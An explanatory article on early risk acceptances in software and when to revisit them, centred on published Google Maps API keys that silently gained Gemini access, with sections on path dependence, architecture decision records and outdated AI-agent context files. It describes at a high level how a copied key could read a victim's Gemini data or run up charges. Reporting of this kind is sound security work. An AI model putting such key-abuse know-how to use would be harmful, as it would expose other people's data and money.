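# Early safety tradeoffs in AI-integrated software and when to reopen them

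## What a recorded risk acceptance is and how a new feature can invalidate it

In software engineering, a risk acceptance is a decision to live with a known risk under certain conditions, stated or unstated. Teams make many of these decisions early in a project, when they know least about what the software will become. They record some of them in design documents or short notes on individual decisions, and makers of systems that can injure people often write a formal argument for safety. A later feature, a new group of users or a more capable AI model can remove a condition the acceptance depended on, while the written record stays the same. Engineers, regulators and AI companies disagree about what should require a team to revisit the decision.

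### The Google API keys

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. For years, the keys Google issued for services such as Google Maps identified a customer's project for billing. A map on a web page loads in the visitor's browser, which needs the key, so Google's Maps documentation told developers to paste the key into the page's HTML, where any visitor can read it. According to a February 2026 report by the trade news site PPC Land, the security checklist for Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, described such keys as "not secret" and told developers they could safely embed them in client code.

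Under this advice, a stranger could still copy a key and load maps at its owner's expense. Owners could tell Google to accept the key only from their own website, but a script can fake the header used for that check, according to Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide from a firm that scans websites for leaked keys. According to PPC Land, someone reportedly raised this weakness with Google in 2024, and Google closed the report without a fix. Google's position was defensible for a key that opened nothing private, because the worst outcome was an unwanted bill, which owners could limit by setting a quota.

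Google later launched the Gemini API, through which programs use its Gemini AI models. In February 2026 Joe Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, described what this did to keys already on the web. Leon, then a researcher at the security company Truffle Security, broke it into three steps:

1. A developer creates a key and puts it in a public web page to show a map. At this point the key is harmless.
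2. Someone enables the Gemini API on the same Google Cloud project, perhaps years later and perhaps only for an internal prototype. The published key now works for Gemini as well.
3. Nobody warns the developer. Google showed no confirmation dialog and sent no email.

The key stayed the same while more services came to accept it. From the second step on, anyone who copied the key from the page could, with a single command, read files and cached text that the project's owner had stored through the Gemini API, run AI requests on the owner's account, or use up the quota and so stop the owner's own service.

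PPC Land overstated the change when it wrote that every existing key in a project gained this access. Leon recommends auditing for two kinds of key, those with no restriction on which APIs they may call and those that explicitly list the Gemini API. A key restricted to Maps did not gain access, and the Maps documentation did remind developers to restrict keys before using them in production. Leon still does not attribute the problem to customer misconfiguration, because the developer published a harmless key, as instructed, and somebody else's later action turned it into a credential. The case against the customers is also weaker because new keys were unrestricted by default.

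To measure the scale, Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 2.29 billion web pages. It found 2,863 live keys that gave access to Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies, recruiting firms and Google itself. One key had been in the source code of a Google product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, on a page that didn't use generative AI. When Leon sent that key to the Gemini API, Google's server returned a list of models.

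The count is probably low, because the archive covers only part of the web and no mobile apps. The security firm Quokka scanned 250,000 apps and found Google keys written into 39.5 percent of them, more than 35,000 different keys. The scan counted Google keys whether or not they opened Gemini.

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google judged the behaviour to be intended. This was true in a narrow sense, because an unrestricted key works for every API the project has enabled, and Gemini had become one of those. The researchers objected, and by 1 December they had supplied examples from Google's own websites. The next day Google reclassified the report from a customer issue to a bug, raised its severity and asked for the full list of keys. On 12 December it shared a repair plan, and it began cutting exposed keys off from Gemini. In January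 2026 it classified the flaw as a privilege escalation, meaning that someone could obtain more access than they had been granted. It was still working on the root cause in February, when the 90-day disclosure window closed and Leon published. The mechanism had not changed between Google's first judgement and its second, but Google had learned that its own engineers had left such keys in public view, which made it hard to blame the problem on customers' carelessness.

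Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) collects victims' own accounts of the charges they faced: a 10,000-dollar bill for a small Canadian business, 82,000 dollars within 48 hours for one developer, and a claimed million dollars for another. The 82,000-dollar case involved a stolen Gemini key that may not have originally been a Maps key, so the reports are better evidence of how much a leaked Gemini key can cost than of how often the leaked key was an old public one.

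Google closed the gap in stages. On 7 May 2026, it began blocking long-unused unrestricted keys. According to Abbi Labs, new keys from AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, have been of a different type, called authorization keys, since 28 May. An authorization key belongs to an account with its own permissions and works only for Gemini by default. According to Google, the Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June. An old-style key would still work for both Maps and Gemini if its owner had explicitly listed both. Google planned to end this in September 2026 by rejecting all old-style keys, including restricted ones.

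The written advice changed more slowly. The day after Leon's article appeared, the Firebase checklist still had its old wording, with no caveat about Gemini. Firebase now tells developers never to allow the Gemini Developer API on a publicly accessible key. In *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, Yankulin, a Google engineer, goes further and tells readers never to store a key where others can easily see it. No website with a Google map can strictly follow that rule, because the browser needs the key. Google and its customers therefore still accept the old risk for Maps and Firebase keys, but now on the written condition that those keys don't allow access to the Gemini Developer API.

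### Assumptions, threat models and triggers

Safety engineers call that condition an assumption, meaning something that must hold for a risk acceptance to remain justified. For the Maps keys, the assumption was roughly that no service that held private data or could run up very large charges would ever accept the key. Nobody seems to have written this down, because for over a decade it was too plainly true to need recording. Someone who reviewed the original acceptance in 2020 with full information would have approved it again, so it was not a mistake in the ordinary sense.

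A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by which routes and with what abilities. Before Gemini, the threat model for a published Maps key needed to cover little more than someone copying the key and running up map charges on the owner's account. After somebody enabled Gemini on the project, the same person could read the company's uploaded documents without any new skill. A team that updated its threat model only when it learned of more capable attackers would have missed this change.

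A reopening trigger is an event, date or measurement that requires a team to review a past risk acceptance. A team with a public key could have done this review whenever it enabled a new API on the key's project, or once a year as part of a check of all published keys. For a measurement, Yankulin describes a Google Cloud metric that counts requests by key and by service. A team could set an alarm on it for any Gemini request made with a Maps key. The alarm would catch the problem late, after somebody, possibly an intruder, had already used the key for Gemini.

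A trigger of this kind still depends on someone acting on it. Under forced reopening, which is stricter, the review must happen whether or not anyone asks for it, and the old acceptance lapses unless the team renews it. Google's June change had a similar effect on its customers. Gemini requests made with an unrestricted key failed, so a team that had never thought about its key had to decide what the key was for before those requests would work again.

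A later Firebase measure goes beyond forced reopening by permanently ending a risk acceptance. Firebase set 2 November 2026 as the date it would start blocking Gemini requests without proof that they come from a genuine copy of an app. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reports that developers with older versions still in use may postpone the block, and so keep accepting the risk of abuse, but only until 21 January 2027.

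Google has also accepted a related risk with no date attached. Leon, by then at Aikido Security, found in ten trials that deleted Google keys keep working for up to 23 minutes. PPC Land's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for 23 minutes, research shows* (2026) reports that Google closed the finding as "won't fix", which is a risk acceptance even if nobody at Google would use the term. The delay affects the advice above because Yankulin's first recommendation to anyone who suspects a theft is to delete the key.

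### What the documents contain

Software teams have several places to write an acceptance down, and these differ in how much of the reasoning a later reader can recover.

A decision record is a short document, often a single page, that gives one design decision with its context and consequences. Programmers often call it an architecture decision record, or ADR. The usual fields are a title, a status, the context, the decision and the consequences, where the status shows among other things whether a newer record has replaced this one. Suppose a retail company had put a map of its shops on its website in 2022 and had kept such a record. It might have looked like this, with a last row that the team would not have thought to include:

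| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Publish the Maps API key in the shop-finder page |
| Status | Accepted, March 2022 |
| Context | The map loads in the visitor's browser, which needs the key. Google's documentation tells developers to place it in the page. |
| Decision | Put the key in the page source. Accept requests only from the company's own domain. Leave the list of permitted APIs at its default. |
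| Consequences | Strangers may copy the key, fake the domain and load maps at the company's expense. The team accepts this and sets a daily quota. |
| Assumption (unstated) | No API on this Google Cloud project, now or later, will give a holder of this key private data or let them run up large charges. |

Once a colleague enables Gemini on the project, the last row is false, though every other row is still accurate. Without that row, an engineer who checks the record against the live page in 2025 would find the key where the record puts it, the domain check switched on and the quota in place, and would have no reason to look further. With the row included, the engineer can test it against the project's list of enabled APIs, which takes a few minutes to read.

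A design document is longer, and teams write it before they build something. It typically covers the work's goals, what was deliberately left out, the background, the proposed design, the alternatives considered, and concerns such as security and privacy. The rejected alternatives are especially useful to a later reader. For the shop finder, one might have been a small server that holds the key and fetches map data for the browser, which the team rejected as needless work for a key that was not secret. Google now recommends such a server for apps that call Gemini, so a reader who finds the rejected option and the reason for it can see that the reason no longer holds. But the document would cover only the shop-finder page, and the colleague who enabled Gemini was working elsewhere in the same cloud project and had no reason to open it.

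In a safety case, the makers of a system argue step by step that it is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting, and they back the argument with evidence. Engineers developed the practice in industries such as nuclear power, railways and offshore oil, and some AI companies have adopted it. A safety case has four main parts. The claims are the statements it is meant to establish, and the evidence is the test results, analyses and operating records relevant to them. The arguments explain why the evidence supports the claims. The context specifies the system version, use and setting to which the safety case applies.

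In a safety case for the shop finder, the top claim would be that publishing the key exposes the company to a small bill at worst. The argument would be that the key works only for map services and that the quota limits their cost, and the evidence would be the project's list of enabled APIs. The context would be a project used only for the public website. Enabling Gemini contradicts the evidence and probably the context as well, and anyone who compared the safety case with the project would see this immediately. But hardly any company would write a safety case for a shop map, with good reason. The acceptances that a feature most easily undermines may well be small ones like this, which nobody thought worth documenting thoroughly.

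### How software outgrows an acceptance

In the Google case, the system changed when someone added an AI service to a project that already contained map services, and an old key connected the two. Changes of this kind usually leave a trace, because somebody has to switch something on, merge some code or sign a contract. But that person may not know that an earlier decision depends on the old arrangement.

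The use of a system can also change while its parts stay the same. Suppose the company's Gemini prototype at first held only invented test documents. An exposed key that opened it would have been embarrassing and possibly expensive. Then the sales staff find the prototype helpful and start uploading customers' contracts. No engineer has changed a setting, but the same exposed key now gives access to confidential papers. A review process that covers only changes to code or configuration would miss this.

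Lastly, a component of the system can become more capable. Suppose a team lets an AI assistant run commands on a test machine without supervision because it has seen the model lose its way after a few steps. The supplier then replaces the model with one that can work on a task for hours and get around obstacles on its own. The team's code, the assistant's permissions and the tasks people give it haven't changed, but the team has lost a limitation it was relying on as a safeguard. The only visible sign may be a new version number, or there may be none if the supplier keeps the old name.

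These categories overlap, and the right one can depend on who is looking. To the project's owner, enabling Gemini was a change to the system. To the developer who maintained only the shop-finder page, the system would have seemed unchanged, but a familiar key could now do more. Only Google was in a position to see both the old advice and the new service, and it first judged that everything was working as intended. Early choices also tend to become harder to reverse over time, which economists call path dependence, so even a team that notices the change has reasons to leave the decision alone. What should force a review when the people who know about an acceptance do not see the change, and those making the change do not know about the acceptance?

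## Why early risk acceptances persist

Path dependence helps explain how an old risk acceptance can survive because too much other work has come to depend on it. Economists developed the theory by studying competition between technologies, and management researchers later extended it to organisations.

### Keyboards and increasing returns

In 1867 Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter whose metal typebars jammed when someone struck the keys in quick succession. He spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and in 1873 mechanics at the manufacturer Remington finished the layout now called QWERTY. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), a University of Strathclyde discussion paper, concluded that the layout was about as good a solution as its designers could have found to "a serious but transient problem". By the 1890s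 other typewriter designs could avoid the jams, yet the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which used Remington's keyboard from its start in the late 1880s. A machine was worth more to an office that could hire people who knew its keys. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists had reason to learn QWERTY, which gave other offices more reason to buy the machines. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David calls a sequence of economic changes path dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can strongly influence its outcome.

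Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, expressed the idea mathematically. Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer, which economists call increasing returns. A buyer who prefers A gets aR + r·nA from choosing A and bR + r·nB from choosing B, in the notation of *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a description of the model for computer simulation. Here nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters of each technology, and r is the value each adopter adds. This buyer chooses B once r·(nB − nA) exceeds aR − bR.

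If a person's natural preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1, people who prefer technology A will choose B once B leads by more than 10 adopters. Until either technology has such a lead, everyone chooses the one they naturally prefer, and the gap between the two changes randomly, like a running tally of coin tosses. Sooner or later the gap crosses one of the thresholds, and every later buyer chooses the leader. The winner therefore depends on the order in which people arrived and is not necessarily the better technology.

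### A permission that other components come to rely on

Suppose a small online shop builds an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. In the first month the team gives the assistant a database account that can read and change everything, because the database holds only invented test orders. The decision record accepts the risk that the assistant will change something it shouldn't. Other components then start using the same account:

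| Month | New component using the account | Real customers in the database | Working days needed to withdraw the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI assistant | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Refund tool | 300 | 4 |
| 8 | Nightly sales report | 2,000 | 6 |
| 14 | Address updates from a delivery firm | 15,000 | 14 |
| 20 | Fraud alerts | 60,000 | 20 |

The fix would take much more work from month 14 because the delivery firm would also have to change its software. The fraud alerts use data from the refund tool and the address updates, so the team would have to retest all three together. Each addition made sense at the time, because using the existing account took an hour, while arranging a new one with narrower rights took two days. Engineers could copy working code from earlier components, and by the second year new staff assumed that this was how the shop's software reached its database.

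Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, would count this as path dependence only because of that feedback. They argue that past investment is not enough, since every investment would then qualify. Each use has to make the next one more attractive, which can happen inside organisations in four ways: a rule works better the more people follow it (coordination), practices that fit together bring more benefit when combined (complementarity), repetition makes a practice more efficient (learning), and people adopt what they expect others to adopt (adaptive expectations). The copied code in the shop is a learning effect, and the new staff's assumption is an adaptive expectation.

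Sydow and colleagues describe an organisation that begins with a wide choice, which feedback then narrows. The process may end in lock-in, where the organisation keeps repeating the old pattern even though a better one is available. Managers can give orders, so lock-in within an organisation is a matter of degree. The shop's director could order the team to withdraw the account tomorrow, but Sydow and colleagues expect purely formal orders to fail more often than not, because such orders don't stop the feedback. As long as a restricted account takes two days to arrange, the team building the next component has a reason to ask for an exception. Making restricted accounts quick to obtain would at least stop the existing account from becoming harder to withdraw.

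The evidence for the organisational theory comes from business cases. Polaroid struggled to turn new research priorities into product development, and newspapers kept to their print routines and missed opportunities online. These cases make it plausible that software teams have similar trouble changing, but they do not measure how often a team keeps accepting a safety risk for this reason.

### Lost reasons

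How hard it is to withdraw the shop's account also depends on whether anyone remembers why each component needs it. In their 2005 paper, *Software Architecture as a Set of Architectural Design Decisions*, Anton Jansen and Jan Bosch argued that the decisions behind a system usually survive only implicitly, in its finished structure, and that knowledge of them "vaporises". An engineer who later finds a broad permission can't tell whether somebody chose it for a reason or never narrowed it. The engineer has a reason to leave it in place, because removing it might break something and leaving it breaks nothing today.

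In a doctoral thesis at the University of Groningen, Tofan gives everyday causes: architects forget their reasons, change jobs, or keep putting off documentation because it would interrupt design work.

*A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Babar and colleagues, 2005) analysed answers from 81 software practitioners, nearly all of them in Australia, New Zealand and Asia. Of these, 79 percent said they frequently or always document design assumptions, but only 35.8 percent said the same of a design's weaknesses, the lowest figure for any of the nine kinds of reason in the survey. A risk acceptance describes a known weakness, so it belongs to the kind of reason these practitioners were least likely to document. When they did not document their reasons, 60.5 percent blamed a lack of time or budget.

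The figure for assumptions is better than the vaporisation argument would lead one to expect. It may make actual practice look better than it is, since it rests on architects' own reports and people who care about documentation were probably more likely to answer. Tang and colleagues also point out that the survey could not establish whether another designer would understand what the architects had written. Architects can document only the assumptions they have noticed. In lecture slides on the state of practice, Avgeriou (2017) adds that recorded decisions are often incomplete or out of date.

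### Commitment to an earlier decision

Suppose in month 15 the assistant overwrites forty customers' addresses. The manager who approved the account could withdraw it, but that would mean admitting that the approval no longer holds. Adding a nightly check for unusual changes is easier to defend.

Psychologists call this tendency escalating commitment. People put more into a failing course of action partly to justify having chosen it. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between the divisions of an imaginary company. When the division that was funded first did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more new money than students who had inherited the choice. Mark Keil and other researchers have since studied escalation in software projects, mainly those that kept receiving money after they were visibly in trouble.

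Those findings apply only partly to risk acceptances. Sydow and colleagues distinguish escalation, in which a course of action goes badly from the start, from path dependence, in which a long period of success comes first. An accepted risk usually looks like a success for years because nothing has happened. Escalation can therefore help explain how the manager reacts in month 15, but it does little to explain why nobody questioned the account in month 10.

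People often explain the same reluctance by sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent that no decision can recover. The weeks that the shop's engineers spent building the assistant are a sunk cost, irrelevant to whether the account should stay. Withdrawing the account would take twenty days, which a careful manager should count. A team that says it has "too much invested" in a permission may mean either the work already done or the work needed to withdraw it.

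### Warnings that come to seem normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. Engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that a safe margin remained, and approved further flights. When later flights brought more damage, they treated it as already understood and raised the amount they considered acceptable. In January 1986 a joint failed after a launch in unusually cold weather, and the seven astronauts died.

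Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She found that the engineers and managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and she rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. At each step, they had the last flight's safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable.

The shop's team would be doing something similar if the assistant overwrote a few addresses every month and somebody wrote a script to restore them. After half a year the script would be routine, and the team would no longer treat the overwriting as a warning that the original acceptance was wrong. Programmers often use Vaughan's term for habits like this. But her evidence is a detailed history of one spaceflight programme, which shows that the process can happen among careful people but not how common it is in software companies.

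### Review against the last version only

Code review usually makes gradual change harder to see because a reviewer normally looks at the lines that differ from the current version. Many small changes can then add up to one that nobody would have approved at once. When the team adds the fraud alerts in month 20, the reviewer sees a new component and one line naming the database account. The account hasn't changed, so the review tool does not highlight it. The reviewer compares month 20 with month 19, when the account was already in use and the database held almost as many customers. Only a comparison with month 1 would show that the team accepted the risk for a database with no real customers in it.

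The biologist Daniel Pauly described a similar error in fisheries research in 1995. He argued that each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the normal level, and so underestimated the long-term decline. This is only an analogy for software. To test it directly, researchers could show some reviewers a change beside the last version and others the same change beside the version the team originally accepted, then count how many in each group notice that the acceptance no longer holds.

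### When an acceptance should stand

All of this explains why acceptances persist, but not whether they should. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued for that distinction since 1990, beginning with the keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments in which the faster Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and the historical record in *The Fable of the Keys* and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. According to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, typists in Earle Strong's careful test for the US General Services Administration needed 100 hours of retraining just to regain their old speed, and Strong found no advantage in switching.

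Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stay with an inferior product and found none.

*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, turns the objection into a general argument. Keeping an old technology is not a mistake if switching would cost more than it gained, including the cost of organising the switch. A critic who calls the outcome inefficient has to name a feasible alternative that would have been better after all these costs. The paper distinguishes three degrees of path dependence, which can be applied to the shop's account.

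Under first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. If the database had only ever held test orders, the account would still be a reasonable convenience in month 20, and the acceptance should stand.

In second-degree path dependence, a choice turns out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. The team may regret the account now, but keeping it is still correct if withdrawing it would be worse than accepting the remaining risk. The published Google Maps keys were a second-degree case as long as nobody could have foreseen Gemini.

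Third-degree path dependence is a mistake that persists even though someone knows, or could find out with reasonable effort, that a feasible change would be worth making. Risk acceptances of this kind are the ones to reopen.

In this invented example, whether the shop should withdraw the account depends on how long it will keep the system. If a working day costs 600 dollars, withdrawing the account costs 12,000. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of an incident that would cost the shop 300,000 dollars, an expected loss of 6,000 a year. If the shop plans to replace the whole system in a year, it should keep the account. If the system will run for five more years, the expected loss is about 30,000 dollars before discounting, and the shop should withdraw the account. A cheaper option may be to remove only the account's right to delete records. If that took two days' work and halved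 the expected loss, the shop would spend 1,200 dollars to save an expected 3,000 in the first year alone.

The age of an unreviewed acceptance doesn't show which of the three degrees of path dependence it belongs to. Liebowitz and Margolis put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a better alternative exists, which is fair to a team that has calculated the costs and benefits. When nobody has, old acceptances stand whether or not they are sound, because the figures needed to challenge them come only from a review. Reviews cost money, so a team with two hundred old records has good reason to begin with those whose assumptions it can check in a few minutes.

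Liebowitz and Margolis also believe that third-degree cases are rare, because people who know they would gain from a change will pay to bring it about. Their main example is Sony's Betamax video recorder, which had almost no competition in the American home market for two years. But buyers wanted longer recordings, and they could compare playing times and choose the rival VHS format instead. By mid-1979, VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one.

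The shop's customers have no such choice, because they don't know the account exists. Liebowitz and Margolis define efficiency by the total benefit to society, so harm to customers counts. If an incident would cost the customers another 500,000 dollars, the expected loss rises to 16,000 dollars a year, and withdrawing the account is worthwhile even if the system has one year left. A manager who counts only the shop's losses would keep the account. Someone inside the company has to raise the question for the customers, and that person's team will probably have to do the twenty days of work.

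## The view that a recorded decision stands until someone replaces it

Software architects have a common practice for reopening old decisions. Whoever thinks a decision should change writes a new decision record and argues for the change. If the team agrees, the new record replaces the old one. Until then the old decision stands, however long ago the team made it.

### From proposed to superseded

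Michael Nygard set out the practice in *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, a 2011 post on the blog of the software company Cognitect. He argued that nobody reads or updates large design documents, and that short files have a better chance. A newcomer who can't find the reasons for a puzzling decision can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. Blind acceptance is harmless while the decision is still valid, but if the project's circumstances have changed, it leaves a bad decision in place. A team with enough of these becomes afraid to change anything. Blind change is also risky, because the old decision may have protected a requirement that nobody has tested yet.

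Each of Nygard's records covers one decision in one or two pages. Teams keep the records beside the program's code in a repository that tracks who changed which file and when. They number the records in order and never reuse a number. A record is "proposed" while people are discussing it and "accepted" once they agree. If the team reverses the decision, it writes a new record, marks the old one "superseded" and adds a link to the replacement, but leaves the rest of the old text unchanged.

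The software author Martin Fowler (2026) is stricter in *Architecture Decision Record*, where he says that nobody should ever reopen or change an accepted record. He means the document, so the team can still reconsider the question, but it puts the new answer in a new record.

*Documenting architecture decisions*, internal guidance from Britain's Government Digital Service, lets a team clarify a record or add consequences that it discovers while building. The team may also rewrite the decision if nobody has implemented any of it. Once someone has implemented part of it, changing the decision requires a new record.

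In the invented shop-finder example, the decision to publish the Maps key might be record 7. If an engineer noticed in 2025 that the key now also gave access to Gemini, the company would record its decision to move the map requests to a server as record 31 and add one line to record 7, "Superseded by 31". An investigator in 2027 could see what the company had accepted, for how long, and what it had believed at the time.

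### The case for leaving accepted decisions alone

A good record saves a team from having the same argument twice. An engineer who dislikes the choice of database can read which alternatives the team rejected and why. If she knows something the team didn't, she can point to the reason that no longer holds. Otherwise, her colleagues can refer her to the record. Fowler thinks writing the record may be even more valuable than having it, because people discover their differences when they have to agree on a text.

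Newcomers gain the most from decision records. In an experience report published by the Agile Alliance, Joe Runde describes spending his first two months at IBM searching through requirements and contacting people by chat, email and phone to learn what the team could and couldn't build. His colleague Michael Keeling then came across Nygard's post. Nygard's early evidence was similar. Between six and ten developers had worked on projects with decision records over about three months, and all said they appreciated the context.

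The ban on editing keeps the record of past decisions accurate. Take the online shop whose AI assistant overwrote forty customers' addresses in month 15. If the manager could edit the original acceptance afterwards, it might read as though the team had weighed the risk to real customers, when the database held only invented orders at the time. The ban also makes it harder to weaken a commitment without anyone noticing, which is a common worry about reopening decisions.

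The practice also takes little work. Teams don't have to reread all their decisions every year to find the few bad ones, and no outside committee has to approve each change. The British government's *architectural decision record framework* recommends records partly so that teams can make architectural decisions themselves without unnecessary approvals.

Actual use often falls short of this. Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues, in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, found that few projects on GitHub kept decision records, though the number was growing every year. About half of the projects that kept them had five or fewer. Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, examined 5,800 records and found that developers had opened about 63 percent of them directly as "accepted" or the equivalent. The researchers interpret this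 as skipping the deliberation that a record should capture.

Some of these records may have been debated thoroughly elsewhere. GDS tells its teams that they needn't write "proposed" in a record because the discussion happens in a pull request, the GitHub page where colleagues review a change before it joins the main code. A later reader who opens only the record won't see that debate. Santana Junior and colleagues also found mostly small correlations between features of the records, such as their length, and measures of project quality. The case for decision records therefore rests more on reasoning and testimony than on measured results.

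### Writing down what would change the decision

Nygard expected that once everyone could see the reasons for a decision, "the time to change old decisions will be clear" from changes in the project's context. The whole view depends on this premise, which requires somebody to know about both the record and the change.

Fowler's advice makes that somewhat more likely. He suggests recording how confident the team is in the decision and which changes in the product's context should prompt the team to re-evaluate it. The shop-finder record could have ended with "Reconsider if anyone enables another API on this project." That sentence would have made the unstated assumption an explicit reason to reopen the decision, but only for someone who read the record.

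Architectural change cases start with a possible change. As InfoQ's *Architectural Change Cases* describes the method, a team writes down a change that would undermine its assumptions and estimates how likely it is. The team then lists the decisions that would have to change, any options for dealing with them, and the rough cost of reversal, often in clothing sizes from S to XL. In the article's example, an insurer launches on-demand cover for people who rent holiday homes and reuses its parent company's underwriting system to save time and money. One change case is that managers later want to insure people who rent boats and recreational vehicles. The parent's system probably can't handle those risks, so the team lists the decision to reuse it under that case.

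Someone about to make a change can look up a change case more easily than they can search every old record for a conflict. A case called "A service with private data joins the maps project" might have caught the attention of the colleague enabling Gemini. But the team would have had to imagine such a service in 2022 and have a reason to spend time on it. InfoQ recommends change cases mainly where reversing a decision could become expensive or risky, which would hardly have applied to a shop map. It also advises using them in moderation because the experiments that go with them take time and money.

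*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) gives a small before-and-after comparison. Weber built an exam-grading application with an AI assistant that wrote all the code. Edits to one exam began appearing in another. The cause was an unrecorded assumption about how the program identified questions, which a later requirement had made false. Several hundred automated tests passed despite the fault, and a person using the program found it.

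The project then began recording decisions with their assumptions and an explicit trigger for revisiting them. It also checked the recorded assumptions against every new requirement, so it didn't rely on anyone remembering them. When a later change strained one of these assumptions, the problem surfaced as expected. This is one case of each kind, in a project whose developer was also its user and subject expert.

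A review date is easier to set than a condition for reopening a decision, because it doesn't require predicting what might change. The Western Australian Government's *ADR Design Guardrails* (2025), a decision record, has the status "Accepted" and a review date one year later. GDS's guidance page is due for review every six months, but the life cycle on that page sets no review dates for decisions.

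### Whether anyone notices

Context files provide large-scale evidence on whether teams notice outdated records. A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds project instructions that an AI coding agent reads at the start of a session. Like decision records, context files are stored alongside the code and contain statements that later changes can make false. They should be easier to keep accurate than decision records because teams may edit them freely.

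*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects for two kinds of statement. A path claim names a folder or file, as in "API handlers live in src/server/routes/". A dependency rule restricts which parts of a program may use which others, for example by forbidding browser code to load server code.

A program extracted 41,090 path claims and compared them with each project's files. The rules needed more interpretation, so a language model picked them out and translated them into a checkable form. Ghimire reviewed every one, and an ordinary program tested the resulting 184 rules against the code.

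The path claims were mostly right. The program could not find 5.3 percent of the paths, but many of those were examples or other paths not meant as claims about the project. After checking a sample by hand, Ghimire and Damian estimated that 2.2 percent of path claims were real errors. They also replayed the files' histories, which included claims that developers had since deleted. Of 44,732 claims that were true when written, 1,151 became false when someone moved or removed the file or folder. Developers or their agents fixed 706 of these, or 61 percent, usually in the same commit (a saved set of changes) that altered the code. The other 445 remained at the end of the study, typically about two months after they had become false.

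The rules did worse. Ghimire confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the 184 rules, or 18 percent, on the day they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. The true share is probably higher, because a check of 40 rules that had seemed intact found five with breaks that the program had missed. In one project, a rule banned the business code from importing a standard data-handling tool. That code imported the tool in 107 places when the rule was written and in the same number at the end.

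One explanation for the difference is that a wrong path causes an error when an agent looks for the folder, so someone corrects the file. A program that breaks a dependency rule, however, usually keeps running. The assumption behind a risk acceptance can also stop being true without causing an error. The shop-finder page, for example, kept showing its map after Gemini was enabled.

The broken rules are still an imperfect test of Nygard's premise. Only four rules held when written and were broken later, and the typical project was observed for about two months. Many of the other broken rules seem to describe a goal, such as dropping an old library, and their teams may have known that the code didn't comply yet. The study shows that a written rule and the code can disagree throughout the observation period without anyone resolving the disagreement or marking the rule as a goal. It provides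 less evidence about whether teams notice when a true statement becomes false.

Treude and Baltes (2026) tested for that change in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*. They searched context files in 356 repositories for names of functions, files and other code elements that had existed when the context file was first added but had since disappeared. They found at least one such name in 23.0 percent of the repositories, though only 1.27 percent of the 18,048 references they could verify were outdated. One of them manually checked 50 of the references flagged as outdated and found that 32 were. The method also misses names that developers added in later edits, so they present the 23.0 percent as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

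In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that developers in company repositories had never modified 73.8 percent of AI configuration files, a category that includes context files. An untouched file may still be accurate. The researchers also found some evidence in favor of writing these files. In open-source projects that adopted a coding agent as their first AI tool, one measure of code complexity rose by 27 percent where the team had committed such files and by 53 percent where it had not. The researchers acknowledge that teams that write these files may simply be more careful in general.

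### How an agent extends an outdated decision

A new employee who read a ban on a tool and then found the tool in 107 places would probably ask a colleague. A coding agent starts each session with no memory of the project and usually has nobody to ask while it works. If it treats the context file as true, it applies an outdated line to every new piece of code, and more code comes to depend on the old decision.

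Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, gave agents a written standard and working code that contradicted it. The standard might call for storing money in whole cents while the code divided it as decimal fractions. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every disputed point. They still did so when the standard demanded the worse practice and the code showed the better one.

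The researchers then measured how a bad standard affected what agents wrote. Agents wrote the better form every time with a correct standard, 33 percent of the time with no standard and only the code to learn from, and never with a standard that called for the worse form. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than keeping it.

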